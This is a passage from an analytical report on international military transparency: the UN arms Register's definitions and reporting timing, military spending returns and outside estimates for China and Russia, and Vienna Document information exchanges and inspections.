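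Repeated figures just below a limit are good evidence that planners are watching the limit, but weaker evidence of a false declaration, because a government can also avoid observers honestly by keeping its exercise small. The most plausible reading of 2017 is that Russia defined the exercise narrowly to keep the number down, but this would be difficult to prove. Satellite photographs and intercepted radio traffic can show how many units were in the field. Proving that the units answered to one command requires their orders, and proving why the organisers divided the forces as they did requires internal planning papers. Foreign governments seldom have such papers, and those that do are reluctant to publish them, so concealment by category usually remains unproven even when it is strongly suspected.

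### Fixed limits or stated purposes

A definition can use a number, such as 16.5 tonnes, or a purpose, such as "designed, equipped or modified to engage targets". Numbers leave less to argue about, because an official can look up a tank's weight and a rival can estimate a ship's size from a good photograph. But numerical limits become outdated as technology and warfare change, and a government can avoid reporting by staying below them. For a decade, the artillery limit excluded the mortars used in African wars. A size limit for AI computing clusters would probably become outdated much faster, since chips improve far more quickly than guns.

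Definitions based on purpose last longer than size limits. The experts of 2013 could tell states to report armed drones as combat aircraft before anyone had rewritten the definition, because a drone that fires missiles plainly attacks targets. They could not have reinterpreted a minimum weight that way. But purpose is open to dispute, as with trainers and loitering munitions, and the government filling in the form decides first. If it says an aircraft is for training, other states need details of its wiring and weapon fittings to prove otherwise.

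Purpose is even harder to apply to whole categories. In 2016, some experts defended the existing seven categories as the weapons of offensive war. Others replied that the Register was supposed to reveal excessive accumulations of arms, whatever a weapon's characteristics. The second view is closer to the 1991 resolution and would support including air defence. It would also support including almost anything else an army buys in quantity, so the experts would still have to decide what to leave out.

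The warship definition combines the two approaches. Its limit of 500 tonnes is easy to apply, and its clause on missiles and torpedoes covers smaller boats that are dangerous for their size. That clause sets a minimum range, which is harder for outsiders to check. A photograph shows roughly how large a boat is, but not whether its missiles fly 20 km or 30.

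## Which event makes a weapon reportable

Governments declare a weapon that fits one of the categories only after it reaches a certain point in its life. A combat aircraft can take twenty years to develop, and air forces may fly it for forty more. *Transparency in the arms life cycle* (Hagelin, Bromley and colleagues, 2006) divides a weapon's life into four phases: spending and production (including research), transfers, stocks, and disposal. The Register has no column for research, prototypes or orders.

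### One combat aircraft, stage by stage

Suppose a European state develops its own fighter and reports fully to every exchange it belongs to. Other governments would learn roughly the following.

| Stage | The Register | UN spending report | Vienna Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Nothing | Part of the research total | Nothing definite |
| Prototype | Nothing | Part of the research total | Nothing definite |
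| Order | Nothing | Nothing until the state pays | Major purchases, in outline |
| Delivery | One more combat aircraft procured | Part of the procurement total | Type and number, in the deployment plan for that year |
| Entry into service | One more combat aircraft in holdings | Part of the running costs | Technical data, then a demonstration |
| Disposal | Lower holdings, or an export if the state sells it | Nothing identifiable | Lower holdings |

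While a weapon is being researched, other governments see only spending figures, which give little detail. Hagelin and colleagues found that published figures generally do not separate basic research from development, or work on rifles from work on missiles. Government military spending also excludes research that arms companies pay for themselves. A jump in reported research spending therefore shows that a state is developing more than before, but not which weapons it is developing.

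A prototype aircraft has to fly, so outsiders often see it long before any declaration is due. Photographs of China's J-20 stealth fighter had spread online by the time it first flew in January 2011, and it entered service in 2017. If China reported national production at the minimum level, the J-20 would have appeared in the Register years after the photographs, as an unnamed addition to a total.

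The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* requires earlier and fuller notice. Under paragraphs 13 and 14, each state tells the others by 15 December which major weapons it plans to deploy in the following year, with their type and total number, and how far they will replace existing ones. Paragraph 11.2 requires technical data on a new type when the state first announces plans to deploy it, or at the latest when it first deploys it. Under paragraph 31, the first state to deploy a new type must demonstrate it to the other participants within a year. Paragraph 15 covers longer-term defence plans, including major purchases, in more general terms.

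All this still provides little warning. A state that deploys a fighter on 1 January gives its neighbours 17 days' notice, and one that waits until 31 December gives just over a year. States also have to provide technical data and a demonstration only for weapons deployed in the document's zone, which covers Europe and the former Soviet states of Central Asia. Russia could introduce a new fighter in its Far East, or the United States in Nevada, without having to provide either.

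### Why governments report late

Governments have good reasons to wait until a weapon exists before reporting it. The most obvious is secrecy, because a rival that learns of a research programme can start on a countermeasure before the weapon is finished.

Many projects also fail or shrink, so a declared plan can mislead even when the government is honest. The US Army cancelled its Comanche helicopter in 2004 after spending about $7 billion and flying two prototypes. The US Air Force originally planned 132 B-2 bombers and received 21. If the United States had declared that plan, the Soviet Union might have prepared for a force six times as large as the one that was built.

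Deliveries are also easier to count than research programmes, which have no natural unit. An aircraft has a serial number and a date on which the air force accepted it, and the seller of an imported aircraft keeps its own record. The purpose of research may also be unclear. Hagelin and colleagues note that a state could justify most biological weapons research, short of large-scale production, as threat assessment. Combat aircraft research is less ambiguous, but a prototype still doesn't show whether the state will buy 20 aircraft or 400.

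If a weapon is reported only on delivery, neighbours hear about it after the decision they might have wanted to influence. By then, the state has paid for development, factories have hired workers, and a buyer who cancels may owe compensation. Norway chose the American F-35 fighter in November 2008 and received its first two in 2015. A report covering 2015 was due at the end of May 2016, seven and a half years after the choice. The reporting timetable accounts for only a small part of that gap. UNODA set 31 May 2026 as the deadline for data on 2025, so a weapon delivered in January 2025 could go unreported for almost 17 months and one delivered in December for five.

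Norway's report would still have come early in the force's build-up. Norway did not declare its first F-35s ready for operations until November 2019, and the last of its 52 arrived in 2025. A neighbour reading the figure for 2015 would have known of two aircraft while 50 were still to come. Delivery reports give the most warning for purchases like this, because modern weapons usually arrive a few at a time and crews need years to master them. They give the least warning for second-hand weapons, since a state could take 300 used tanks from a friendly army's stocks in one summer and have most of them in service before its report was due.

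Secrecy also makes late reports less useful for restraining an arms race. Norway's choice was public from the start, so nobody needed the Register to learn of it. When a government hides its orders and prototypes, its neighbours depend much more on the delivery figure, which comes when they can do least about the weapons. The problem could be worse with AI models, since a developer can use a model internally before releasing it.

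The Register allows one statement about the future. A state that doesn't intend to import or export any major weapons for three years may file a "rolling" nil report, which is valid for that period. The report gives no notice of a purchase, but a state that files one and then buys tanks during that time has contradicted its own declaration.

### Building under licence

A state can buy the right to make a weapon instead of buying the weapon. The supplier provides the design and technology, and usually some of the parts, and factories in the buyer's country build the weapon. Russia agreed in 2000 to let India build 140 Su-30MKI fighters this way. An Su-30 delivered complete from Russia to India counts as a Russian export and an Indian import, while an identical one built in India counts as procurement through national production.

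UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, says that many states are turning to such arrangements. They do not report a transfer because no complete weapon travels from one country to another. The Register therefore loses its best built-in check, a second report from the other side of the deal. Only one government is left to declare the weapon, and it is free to omit it, as most do. Nine of the 43 states that reported to the Register for 2018 gave figures on national production, according to the 2020 survey by Wezeman and colleagues. By the end of August 2022, UNIDIR counted only four states that had given such figures for 2021.

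Licences may also matter more in the long run than deliveries, because imported fighters wear out, while a state that learns to build them may be able to keep producing more. The Small Arms Survey (2007), a research project in Geneva, warned in its work on licensed rifles and similar weapons that a supplier cannot take back production know-how after sharing it. Fighters are far harder to copy than rifles, and a licensee that depends on foreign engines or electronics remains partly under its supplier's control. The Register does not show either the know-how or the dependence.

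Weapons produced under license can be counted as transfers, and SIPRI's list for 1992, the Register's first year, included them alongside ordinary trade. SIPRI dates each transfer by when the buyer's armed forces receive the finished weapons, wherever the factory is, because it reasons that where a weapon is made matters little to someone tracking the spread of military capability.

This method has produced odd results. In 2021 SIPRI ranked Russia as the second-largest recipient of Ukrainian arms in 2016–20, although Ukraine had banned military exports to Russia in June 2014. The ranking rested on 15 An-148 transport aircraft. A Russian company had built them in Russia under a 2005 licence from Antonov, the Ukrainian firm that owns the design, and delivered the last in 2018. Ukraine was reportedly meant to supply about 30% of the components. SIPRI could not establish whether the ban covered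 the existing licence, or whether the Russian company had replaced the Ukrainian parts with its own. SIPRI kept the aircraft in its database and noted the uncertainty.

Transport aircraft fall outside the Register's categories, but a licensed fighter could raise the same questions. SIPRI can publish a judgement and revise it later, but a Ukrainian official deciding whether to declare an export to a hostile neighbour, during a ban on such exports, would have been in a much more awkward position. Counting only finished weapons that change hands between states spares governments that decision but misses a growing part of the trade.

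### When a transfer takes place

Even for finished weapons, governments can disagree about the date of a transfer. A weapon may leave the factory in one year, become the buyer's property in the next, and reach the buyer's territory later still. UNODA's information booklet on the Register sets out procedures, agreed by government experts in 1992, that treat a transfer as a change of title (legal ownership) and control, normally combined with physical movement across a border. A transfer can also occur without such movement if the buyer takes title and control inside the supplier's country. The experts did not fix when a transfer takes effect, so each state applies its own criterion and is invited to explain it on the form.

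Norway's first F-35s went to a US air base in Arizona, where Norwegian pilots trained on them, and none landed in Norway until November 2017. A state that counts a transfer when title passes would date the first transfer to 2015, while one that counts a transfer when the aircraft arrives in the country would date the first to 2017. If the seller used one criterion and the buyer the other, their reports would disagree for several years even though both were truthful.

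These differences should cancel out over time. If a seller ships 20 tanks in December 2024 and the buyer receives them in January 2025, the two reports conflict in both years, but each side's total for the two years is 20. Someone looking for concealed deals should therefore compare totals over several years before suspecting anyone.

Under the Arms Trade Treaty, two parties' figures for the same deal can differ permanently. The Stimson Center (2025), a research institute in Washington, notes that the treaty requires annual reports on "authorized or actual" exports and imports. One party may report the licences it granted, and another the weapons that moved. If the seller reports a licence to export 50 armoured vehicles and the buyer takes only 30, the seller's figure will remain 20 too high. However, a report on licences can reveal a deal before delivery, which the Register cannot do.

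According to a World Trade Organization (WTO) guide, the treaty does not define "export" or "import" either. It does exclude weapons that a state moves abroad for its own use and still owns. When the United States sends its own tanks to a base in Poland, that does not count as an export, even though Poland's neighbours may care more about those tanks than about any that Poland buys.

### Importers exposed, producers hidden

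The Register mainly counts deliveries across borders, so it is still open to the objection raised in 1925 that importers disclose far more than producers. Wezeman and colleagues found that most of the 23 states that reported only their transfers for 2018 had no industry able to make most of the weapons the Register covers. Those states' reports, if accurate, therefore revealed nearly everything they had acquired.

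An importer cannot keep its purchases out of the Register by declining to report them, because exporters report them too. The ten largest exporters accounted for 90% of the world's arms exports in 2015–19, and nine of them reported their exports for 2018. Only a country that makes its own weapons can keep its purchases out by not reporting. Hagelin and colleagues thought this disparity was a political obstacle to fuller reporting, especially in the Middle East, where complete import data would in effect disclose the stocks of countries that make few weapons themselves.

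When Wezeman and colleagues sought views in South East Asia in 2023, officials from Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore acknowledged the imbalance but did not think it undermined the Register's wider goal. They also said the imbalance had played no part in discussions about whether to report.

Their view makes some sense, because a government in a region of importers gives up information about its own purchases and can get the same information about its neighbours'. If Malaysia and the Philippines both buy most of their major weapons abroad, a register of transfers reveals about as much about one as the other. They get a worse bargain with China, which has maritime disputes with both and makes most of its own weapons. A Philippine official can learn very little from the Register about the Chinese ships in disputed waters.

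The three governments are a small sample of the region's eleven, and are probably more favorable to reporting than the rest. Singapore had reported for 29 of the 31 years from 1992 to 2022, more than any other state in the region. Myanmar, which has never reported, was not among those that replied. The interviews are fair evidence that unequal treatment does not deter the officials who fill in the forms in these three countries, but we can learn little from them about governments that refuse to take part.

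In 2019 another expert group discussed giving national production the same status as transfers, and again could not agree. UNIDIR expects that equal status would make the Register look fairer but would do little to increase participation, because many governments lack the staff and procedures to collect the data. Some regional rules already go further. The Inter-American Convention, for example, requires its parties to give notice of new acquisitions from any source.

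The wording has recently moved in the importers' favour. In 2022 the UN General Assembly only invited states to provide data on their holdings and national production. In December 2025 it called upon them to provide this data, using the same verb as for transfers, although the new text adds "voluntarily" and still exempts any state not "in a position to do so".

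## Military spending as a declared total

Spending figures cover much of what the Register leaves out. The UN spending report is meant to include money for research, upgrades, tanker aircraft and home-built weapons. But the total also includes salaries, food, fuel and pensions, so an increase may reflect new missiles or only higher pay.

### From budget cuts to an annual return

The plan behind the UN spending report dates from 1973, according to a review that the United Nations (2010) wrote with SIPRI. That year, the General Assembly took up a proposal to cut the military budgets of the Security Council's five permanent members by 10% and use part of the savings for development aid. The five would first have had to agree on what a military budget contains. Otherwise, a government could have met the target by moving soldiers' pensions to its social security ministry.

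UN experts drew up a standard table for reporting military spending in 1976 and tested it with 14 states. A 1980 General Assembly resolution set 30 April as the yearly deadline for submitting it. In 1982 another expert group proposed price indexes for military goods and exchange rates based on what each currency could buy, and accepted that verification might be necessary. Western governments wanted comparable figures before they would negotiate cuts, but the Warsaw Pact states objected to that condition and the talks failed.

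By 1994 the General Assembly was treating the report purely as a confidence-building measure. But it kept the old table, which was designed for cutting the budgets of great powers, and officials in small countries received the same form.

### What the forms ask for

The standardised form breaks down spending by who received the money and what it paid for. The columns list strategic, land, naval, air and paramilitary forces, central support and command, and military assistance. The rows cover operating costs, procurement and construction, and research and development. Procurement is divided further into aircraft, missiles, nuclear warheads, ships, armoured vehicles, artillery and other items. A complete return would show how much a navy spent on missiles in a given year.

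The General Assembly added a simplified form in 2002, and states can now also send a single figure. The counts in the table come from the 2020 survey by Wezeman and colleagues.

| Form | What the state enters | Returns for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised | Spending by force and purpose, with procurement split by weapon type | 15 |
| Simplified | Land, naval, air and other forces, each split into personnel, operations and maintenance, procurement and construction, research and development, and other | 11 |
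| Single-figure | Total military spending | 3 |
| Nil | A statement that the state has no military spending | 1 |

None of the 15 governments that used the standardised form filled in every field. This may have more to do with bookkeeping than secrecy. For *Practical Guide to State Participation in the UN Report on Military Expenditures*, Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues (2022) examined the budget documents of nearly 150 countries that had not reported in 2020 and 2021, and found that the form's headings did not match those the countries used. For example, a ministry that records spending under "goods and services" has no ready figure for naval operating costs.

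Even a coarse breakdown can be useful. China's returns for the mid-2000s divide its spending about equally between personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. In its return for 2024, equipment accounted for 42.4% of spending. A total alone would have shown that spending was growing, but not that equipment was taking a larger share.

### Why totals are hard to compare

States report military spending in their own currency and at current prices, so inflation can make a real cut look like a rapid build-up. SIPRI (2026) estimates that Iran's military spending fell by 5.6% in real terms in 2025, when annual inflation was 42%. In current rials, spending therefore rose by about 34% (1.42 × 0.944 = 1.34).

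Converting to dollars raises another problem, because a dollar's worth of yuan pays for more soldiers in China than a dollar does in the United States. Analysts can adjust for this with purchasing power parities, which compare what currencies buy. But military prices are often secret, and a rate based on the prices of civilian goods and services, such as rice and haircuts, is a poor guide to the cost of a submarine.

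The declared total may also be planned rather than actual spending. The UN asks for actual spending, but many governments have not closed their accounts by 30 April and send the budgeted figure instead. Russia's 2026 budget shows how far the two can differ. Cooper (2026), in *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War*, calculated that the budget provided for 14.9 trillion roubles of military spending, less than in 2025. But according to SWP, a German foreign policy institute, military spending rose by 30% in the first half of 2026, to 10.7 trillion roubles. That is about 72% of Cooper's figure for the whole year, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same items.

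Definitions cause the most trouble. The General Assembly recommends counting all the money a state spends on "the uses and functions of its military forces", but national budgets seldom follow that definition. Some sort spending by ministry and others by function, so a military hospital may come under defence in one country and health in another. When SIPRI compared UN returns with other data, it found that governments most often left out military pensions, followed by support and command costs and paramilitary forces. Military research can also fall under a general science budget that does not separate it from civilian work.

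Some military funding never enters the main budget. Armed forces may run businesses, hire out guards or buy weapons with oil revenue. Open governments also use separate funds. Germany has expanded its off-budget military funding to work around its limits on borrowing. In Türkiye, a special fund for the arms industry accounts for 22% of military spending, according to SIPRI.

Military aid can be counted as the giver's spending or the receiver's. SIPRI counts financial aid as the giver's, and its figure for the United States fell by 7.5% in 2025 mainly because Washington approved no new financial military aid for Ukraine that year. The fall was not a sign of American restraint, since US spending on nuclear and advanced conventional weapons grew.

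If the UN insisted on one definition, it would probably receive fewer returns. Wezeman and colleagues put participation ahead of comparability, so they advise officials to use their own national accounts and explain what the figures include. This is sensible advice for a voluntary report, but it makes the returns more useful for following one country over time than for ranking countries.

### China's budget and the outside estimates

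China announced a defence budget of 1.78 trillion yuan for 2025, or about $246.5 billion. According to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, SIPRI estimates actual spending at $335.5 billion and IISS at $341 billion, 36% and 38% above the official budget. The US Defense Department said in 2025 that China might be spending 32–63% more than it announced. Applied to the 2025 budget, that range is about $325–402 billion.

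SIPRI's and IISS's estimates of China's military spending are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two share a method. Both start from Beijing's own total and add items they think it omits, such as the armed police and coast guard, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American military research laboratory. If both have missed the same secret fund, both figures will be too low. IISS figures also need care because the institute sometimes uses the official budget. Shephard Media's *China’s modernisation could “gradually erode” US advantage, says IISS* cites a budget of about $235 billion from an IISS comparison of Asian countries.

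SIPRI's itemised estimate of military spending for 2015 was 1,338 billion yuan, compared with the central government's official budget of 887 billion. The main additions were as follows.

| Item added | Billion yuan, 2015 | How SIPRI got the figure | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local government defence spending | 23 | Earlier official figures, brought up to date | Little |
| People's Armed Police | 156 | Earlier official figures, brought up to date | Whether the force is military |
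| Extra research, development and testing | 135 | 90% of the science spending that Beijing did not itemise | The 90% is an assumption |
| Payments to demobilised soldiers | 70 | Official figures to 2012, then assumed growth | Whether the payments are military spending |
| Extra military construction | 57 | Extrapolated from older figures | Age of the data |

Arms imports and the earnings of military businesses made up the remaining 11 billion or so.

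The armed police are the largest item and one of the better documented, since China publishes figures for them. Their central budget for 2025 was 178.8 billion yuan ($25.1 billion), more than a quarter of the gap between the official budget and SIPRI's estimate. CSIS thinks the force really costs much more. Deciding whether to count this spending as military is harder than estimating it. The force answers to China's top military body, but its work includes internal security and law enforcement. The Asan Forum, a journal on Asian affairs, has called its inclusion by SIPRI and IISS "puzzling". A neighbour worried about invasion might leave out most of the force's budget, but one whose fishing boats meet the Chinese coast guard, which is part of the force, would want the coast guard's share included.

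The estimate for research spending is much less certain. SIPRI treated 90% of China's unexplained science spending as military, and its figure of 135 billion yuan implies a total of about 150 billion. If the true share was half, the research figure would fall to 75 billion and SIPRI's whole estimate would drop by about 4%. An older SIPRI commentary conceded that the research figure was "rather large" and would give China one of the world's highest ratios of research to procurement spending.

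At least part of the payments to former soldiers is borderline under SIPRI's own general definition, which includes military pensions but excludes veterans' benefits and demobilisation costs. The construction figure is smaller, but it depended on the assumption that old spending patterns continued through a major reform of the army.

SIPRI later changed its method. Tian and Su (2021), in *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure*, put China's 2019 spending at 1,660 billion yuan, 142 billion less than under the old method. Modern Diplomacy's *China's military modernization is a threat to global security* (2021) reports that the new estimate adds 448 billion yuan to the official budget to cover the armed police, the coast guard, payments to demobilised and retired personnel, research, and construction. SIPRI dropped subsidies to arms companies from the estimate because it lacked accurate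 data, although the companies still receive them.

The revision cut the supposed gap by about a quarter, from 590 billion yuan to 448 billion, although China had not changed its spending or its declaration. The size of the gap is therefore not a reliable measure of Chinese dishonesty.

Older estimates were further from China's official budget. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *You're Right, China Has Cooked the Books* cites an IISS estimate of $62.5 billion when the official figure was $25 billion. In 2002, the Pentagon thought real spending might be as much as four times the announced budget. CSIS suggests that the official figures may now be closer to the truth.

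### The $700 billion claim

China's official military budget for 2024 was $232 billion, but some American politicians and military leaders put its spending at about $700 billion a year. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) rejects the higher figure and estimates $471 billion for 2024. CSIS notes that this is about 1.4 times the value of the same spending at market exchange rates, which implies roughly $336 billion before the adjustment for prices. About $100 billion of the difference from the official budget therefore comes from counting more items. The other $135 billion or so comes from valuing the yuan differently, and would remain even if Beijing published every missing item.

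*China's Defense Spending* (2024), a companion article by the same three researchers, objects that the higher estimates count categories for China without counting similar ones for the United States. This objection is strong, because a comparison should apply the same rules to both countries. The Department of Energy's budget, for example, covers American nuclear weapons, while the Pentagon's does not. China's defence budget may also include spending that inflates its total in a comparison. It pays for disaster relief, which other agencies are due to repay, and for retired senior officers' offices and assistants, which many countries would fund elsewhere.

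### Beijing's reply

Chinese officials reject the outside estimates. In May 2020 Zhang Yesui, then spokesman for China's legislature, denied that the country had any "hidden military spending" and said it had reported to the UN every year since 2007. CSIS found returns from China for only eight fiscal years: 2006 to 2008, 2017, 2020 to 2022, and 2024. The UN's online archive has had technical problems, including an outage in the first half of 2020, so a missing return does not prove that China failed to file one. But China could settle the question by republishing its own copies.

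Even a complete set of returns from China would not answer the main criticism, which is that they don't make clear what the declared total covers. The returns are short, and their usual three headings don't show whether the total includes military satellites or research at civilian institutes. China can fairly say that other countries also leave things out. India's paramilitary police come under its home ministry, and India publishes little about its spending on nuclear weapons and space. The United States also leaves items out, but it publishes enough detail elsewhere for analysts to add them.

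### Russia's secret lines

Outsiders know Russia's total military spending fairly well but know little about what the money is spent on. SIPRI estimates that Russia spent $190 billion on its armed forces in 2025, or 7.5% of its gross domestic product (GDP). Cooper starts with the "National defence" chapter of the amended federal budget, which came to 13.57 trillion roubles, and adds military spending from other chapters to reach 15.96 trillion.

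The additions come to 2.39 trillion roubles. The largest are social support paid by the defence ministry (604 billion), military pensions (557 billion), the National Guard (393 billion) and the border service (244 billion). Another 339 billion goes on the ministry's housing, schools, hospitals and similar services. Cooper had to estimate the border service's budget and about 25 billion roubles of the National Guard's, but these estimates make up less than 2% of total military spending.

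The calculation also shows how much of the spending is secret, because Russia's finance ministry publishes the total for each chapter but not every line within it. The open lines of the defence chapter add up to 2.88 trillion roubles, so the remaining 10.69 trillion must be classified. The classified share grew from about 73% in 2024 to 79% in 2025. The same subtraction gives 242 billion roubles of classified spending in the "Social policy" chapter, which Cooper counts as military. A foreign reader can see roughly how much Russia spends but cannot tell how much of it pays for drones, shells or nuclear missiles.

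Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said in December 2025 that his ministry's spending that year was 7.3% of GDP, close to Cooper's 7.5%. The National (2026) reports that IISS also puts Russia's military spending at 7.3%. Belousov's statement suggests that Cooper has read the budget correctly, but it does not verify the total, because the budget and the statement come from the same government. Cooper's total leaves out spending by regional governments, which pay bonuses to recruits and compensation to the families of dead soldiers.

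### Definition, omission or concealment

As with weapon counts, an official figure and an outside estimate often differ only because they define military spending differently. The best evidence of this is that the missing money is published under another budget heading, as with spending on American nuclear weapons. Local defence spending, the armed police and payments to former soldiers made up more than half of the gap in SIPRI's 2015 estimate for China, and SIPRI derived all three from figures that Beijing had published.

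A government may also leave military spending out of its total because its accounts are poor or an official skipped a line. The 2010 UN review describes weak budget control and widespread off-budget spending in much of sub-Saharan Africa. Other governments can check whether an omission was honest by comparing the return with the state's earlier returns and its reports to the International Monetary Fund, or by asking the state. A state that publishes a higher figure elsewhere, or corrects its return when someone points out the gap, is probably not trying to hide the money.

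Deliberate concealment of military spending is as hard to prove as it was with Zapad-2017, because the proof is usually in internal papers. But foreign governments can estimate the cost of the weapons and forces they see, and check whether the declared budget could have paid for them. This test is weak for China, because Beijing doesn't publish detailed military prices and a shipyard's real costs could differ greatly from an American analyst's guess. A government could easily hide a few billion dollars within that margin of error, though hiding half its spending would be much harder.

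Iran is a stronger case for suspicion. Zubaida Karim, a SIPRI researcher, says in SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) that official figures "almost certainly understate" Iran's spending, because Iran also uses oil revenue outside the budget to pay for missiles and drones. The spending figures don't show whether Iran keeps this money off the books to deceive its neighbours, to get around sanctions or to protect it from rival ministries.

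Russia's classified budget lines are a different case, because Russia still publishes the total. Other governments can see that it is withholding details and roughly how much spending is secret. This gives its neighbours little reassurance, but it is not a false declaration.

### When governments want a higher figure

NATO members now have a reason to overstate their military spending. In June 2025 they agreed to raise it to 5% of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core military needs and up to 1.5% for a wider category that can include protecting infrastructure and preparing civilians for emergencies. SIPRI warned in April 2026 that NATO had given little guidance on where this wider category ends, and that the new targets could blur the line between military and other security spending. Italy reportedly tried in 2025 to count the cost of a bridge to Sicily toward the target.

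Official and independent figures already differ for some NATO members. NATO's figure for Canada's military spending in 2025 was $5.0 billion (13%) above SIPRI's $37.5 billion, and NATO did not publish what the extra money covered. SIPRI could not fully check NATO's figure, even though Canada is an open democracy with a published budget.

Foreign governments therefore cannot correct every declared total in the same direction. They may need to add to China's figure and subtract from Italy's. A government that moves a civilian project into its defence accounts will appear to be arming even if it has bought no weapons, and a rival that takes the larger figure at face value may raise its own spending in response.

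## Regional exchanges in Europe and the Americas

Totals for weapons or military spending do not show where a country keeps its forces. Under the Vienna Document, the 57 OSCE governments agreed to share this information by listing their forces unit by unit and letting foreign officers visit barracks to check. The arrangement worked fairly well for about thirty years, then broke down between Russia and its neighbours when the neighbours most wanted to know what Russia was doing.

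### Unit by unit

By 15 December, each state must list the forces it will have on 1 January in the document's zone, which covers Europe and Central Asia. The OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency* describes a yearly gathering in Vienna where officials exchange this information.

In the Vienna exchange, states report on their armies down to the brigade or regiment, and on their air forces down to the wing or air regiment. For each unit, the state gives its name, the headquarters above it, its peacetime location with coordinates, its authorised number of troops, and how many major weapons of each type it holds. A country with 1,000 tanks could report only that total to the Register. In the Vienna exchange, it might have to declare ten brigades with 100 tanks each, and a neighbour could see that seven of those brigades were near its border and had all the newest models.

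States also report some changes during the year. According to the Arms Control Association, a state must tell the others if it plans to enlarge a combat unit for more than 21 days. Participants also exchange military budgets, and 49 of the 57 states did so for 2019, according to Wezeman and Wezeman's *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*.

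The list has gaps even when it is accurate. It gives authorised rather than actual strength, so a brigade with 4,000 posts may have 2,500 soldiers. It omits ships, as well as forces outside the zone, such as American forces in Texas and Russian forces in Siberia. Rosa-Hernández (2023), in *How Russia’s retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*, notes an American complaint that Russia gave no figures for its forces in Crimea, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Russia has annexed Crimea and recognises Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent countries, while most governments regard Crimea as part of Ukraine and the other two as parts of Georgia.

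Governments keep one another's lists confidential, but a state can publish its own, as Finland does (Glod 2025, *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox*). Foreign intelligence services probably know much of what Finland publishes, but the official figures let them confirm it.

### Visits and their quotas

Other governments can check the list through evaluation visits, in which a small team compares one listed unit with its entry. The unit's commander briefs the team, which can see the troops and major weapons in their normal places. The visit is completed within one working day.

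Inspections cover an area instead of a unit. A government usually asks for one because it suspects the host is holding an exercise large enough to require notice. The inspectors have 48 hours and can survey the area from the ground or the air, but the host may keep them out of military installations and other sensitive places.

A state must accept one evaluation visit a year for every 60 units it lists, or part of 60, up to 15 visits. A state with 130 units must therefore accept three. It must also accept three inspections a year, but no more than one from the same country. Once it has received its full quota, it can refuse further requests until January.

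Governments carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year between 1992 and 2012, according to the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*. The quotas allowed three inspections a year in each of more than 50 states, so governments used a little over half of the inspections available.

The number of visits is small compared with the number of units, but a state that falsifies many entries still runs a serious risk. Suppose it lists 600 units and has to accept ten visits. If v is the number of visits, N the number of units and k the number with false entries, the chance that visitors who choose at random will reach at least one false entry is roughly

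1 − (1 − k/N)^v

With 60 false entries, the chance of detection is about 65% in one year, and with six it is about 10%. A state could therefore hide a few tanks with little risk, but would find it hard to misstate the equipment of a tenth of its army for long. The calculation assumes that visitors recognise false entries, which is optimistic because the host has several days' notice and could borrow tanks from another base. It also covers only listed units, so counting all 31 tanks in a declared battalion would not reveal a brigade that the state has left out.

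Friendly states can also use up one another's quotas. If Belarus inspects Russia in January, the other 55 participants must share the two inspections of Russia left for that year. According to Glod, Russia and Belarus often used their quotas early, partly by inviting each other. Governments have discussed raising the quotas in response but have made slow progress.

### The Global Exchange

The same states also describe their forces outside Europe, but in much less detail. The CSCE text requires each state to report by 30 April on its forces worldwide as they stood on 1 January.

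| | Vienna Document exchange | Global Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Europe and Central Asia | Worldwide |
| Army weapons at home | By brigade or regiment | By field army, or the next level down |
| Forces abroad | By unit, if inside the zone | By service and region |
| Ships | None | Surface warships over 400 tons, submarines over 50 tons |
| Due date | 15 December | 30 April |
| Checks | Evaluation visits and inspections | Written questions |

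The Global Exchange also covers personnel. States report how many conscripts and professionals they have, how many officers and enlisted troops hold each rank, and how many reservists they have called up since the last report. They describe and photograph each type of major weapon in service, and report how many weapons in each category entered service during the previous year, listing imports and home-built weapons separately. States do not report weapons under test until they enter service. Reporting home-built weapons is optional in the Register but has been mandatory in the Exchange since 1995.

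The Global Exchange's categories include equipment that experts have failed to add to the Register, such as bridge-laying vehicles, transport aircraft and transport helicopters. Its size limits for ships also resemble the lower ones that the Register's experts discussed in 2003 but did not adopt. Governments may find it easier to agree on wide categories when only other governments will read the result. But the Global Exchange, like the Register, has no category for ground-to-air missiles, which is the Register's largest omission.

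The text rules out verification, so a government that doubts a figure can only ask about it. Glod reports that some states have failed to submit accurate information, and suggests adding audits or inspections. These would be much harder to arrange than visits in Europe. A government that accepts foreign officers at a barracks in Bavaria may not want them at a base in the Pacific, where its main rival might be a country outside the exchange.

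### Ukraine, 2014 to 2021

The Vienna Document came under severe strain in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine responded by opening its territory to verification visits. According to Wikipedia, it had received 19 by October of that year, involving 27 states, while Russia had received five. Ukraine must have accepted at least one by choice, because the document obliges no state to accept more than 18 in a year. The visitors could not enter areas outside the Ukrainian government's control.

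Ukraine also invited foreign officers under a separate provision for voluntary visits. The OSCE explained at the time that the officers were unarmed and had come to dispel concerns about military activity. Russian-backed separatists took one German-led team of eight hostage, and the OSCE had to mediate. Visits were evidently possible during a conflict, but only where someone wanted the inspectors there and could protect them.

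Efforts to update the document were already failing. Before 2014 Russia repeatedly proposed changes, according to the Arms Control Association, but the United States and its allies showed little interest, mainly because Russia had suspended its part in the European arms limits treaty in 2007. Later in the decade NATO members became willing to modernise the document, but Russia withdrew its proposals and said NATO first had to give up its policy of containment. The 2011 rules therefore remained in force, and Russia could satisfy them on paper by dividing its exercises, as it apparently did with Zapad-2017.

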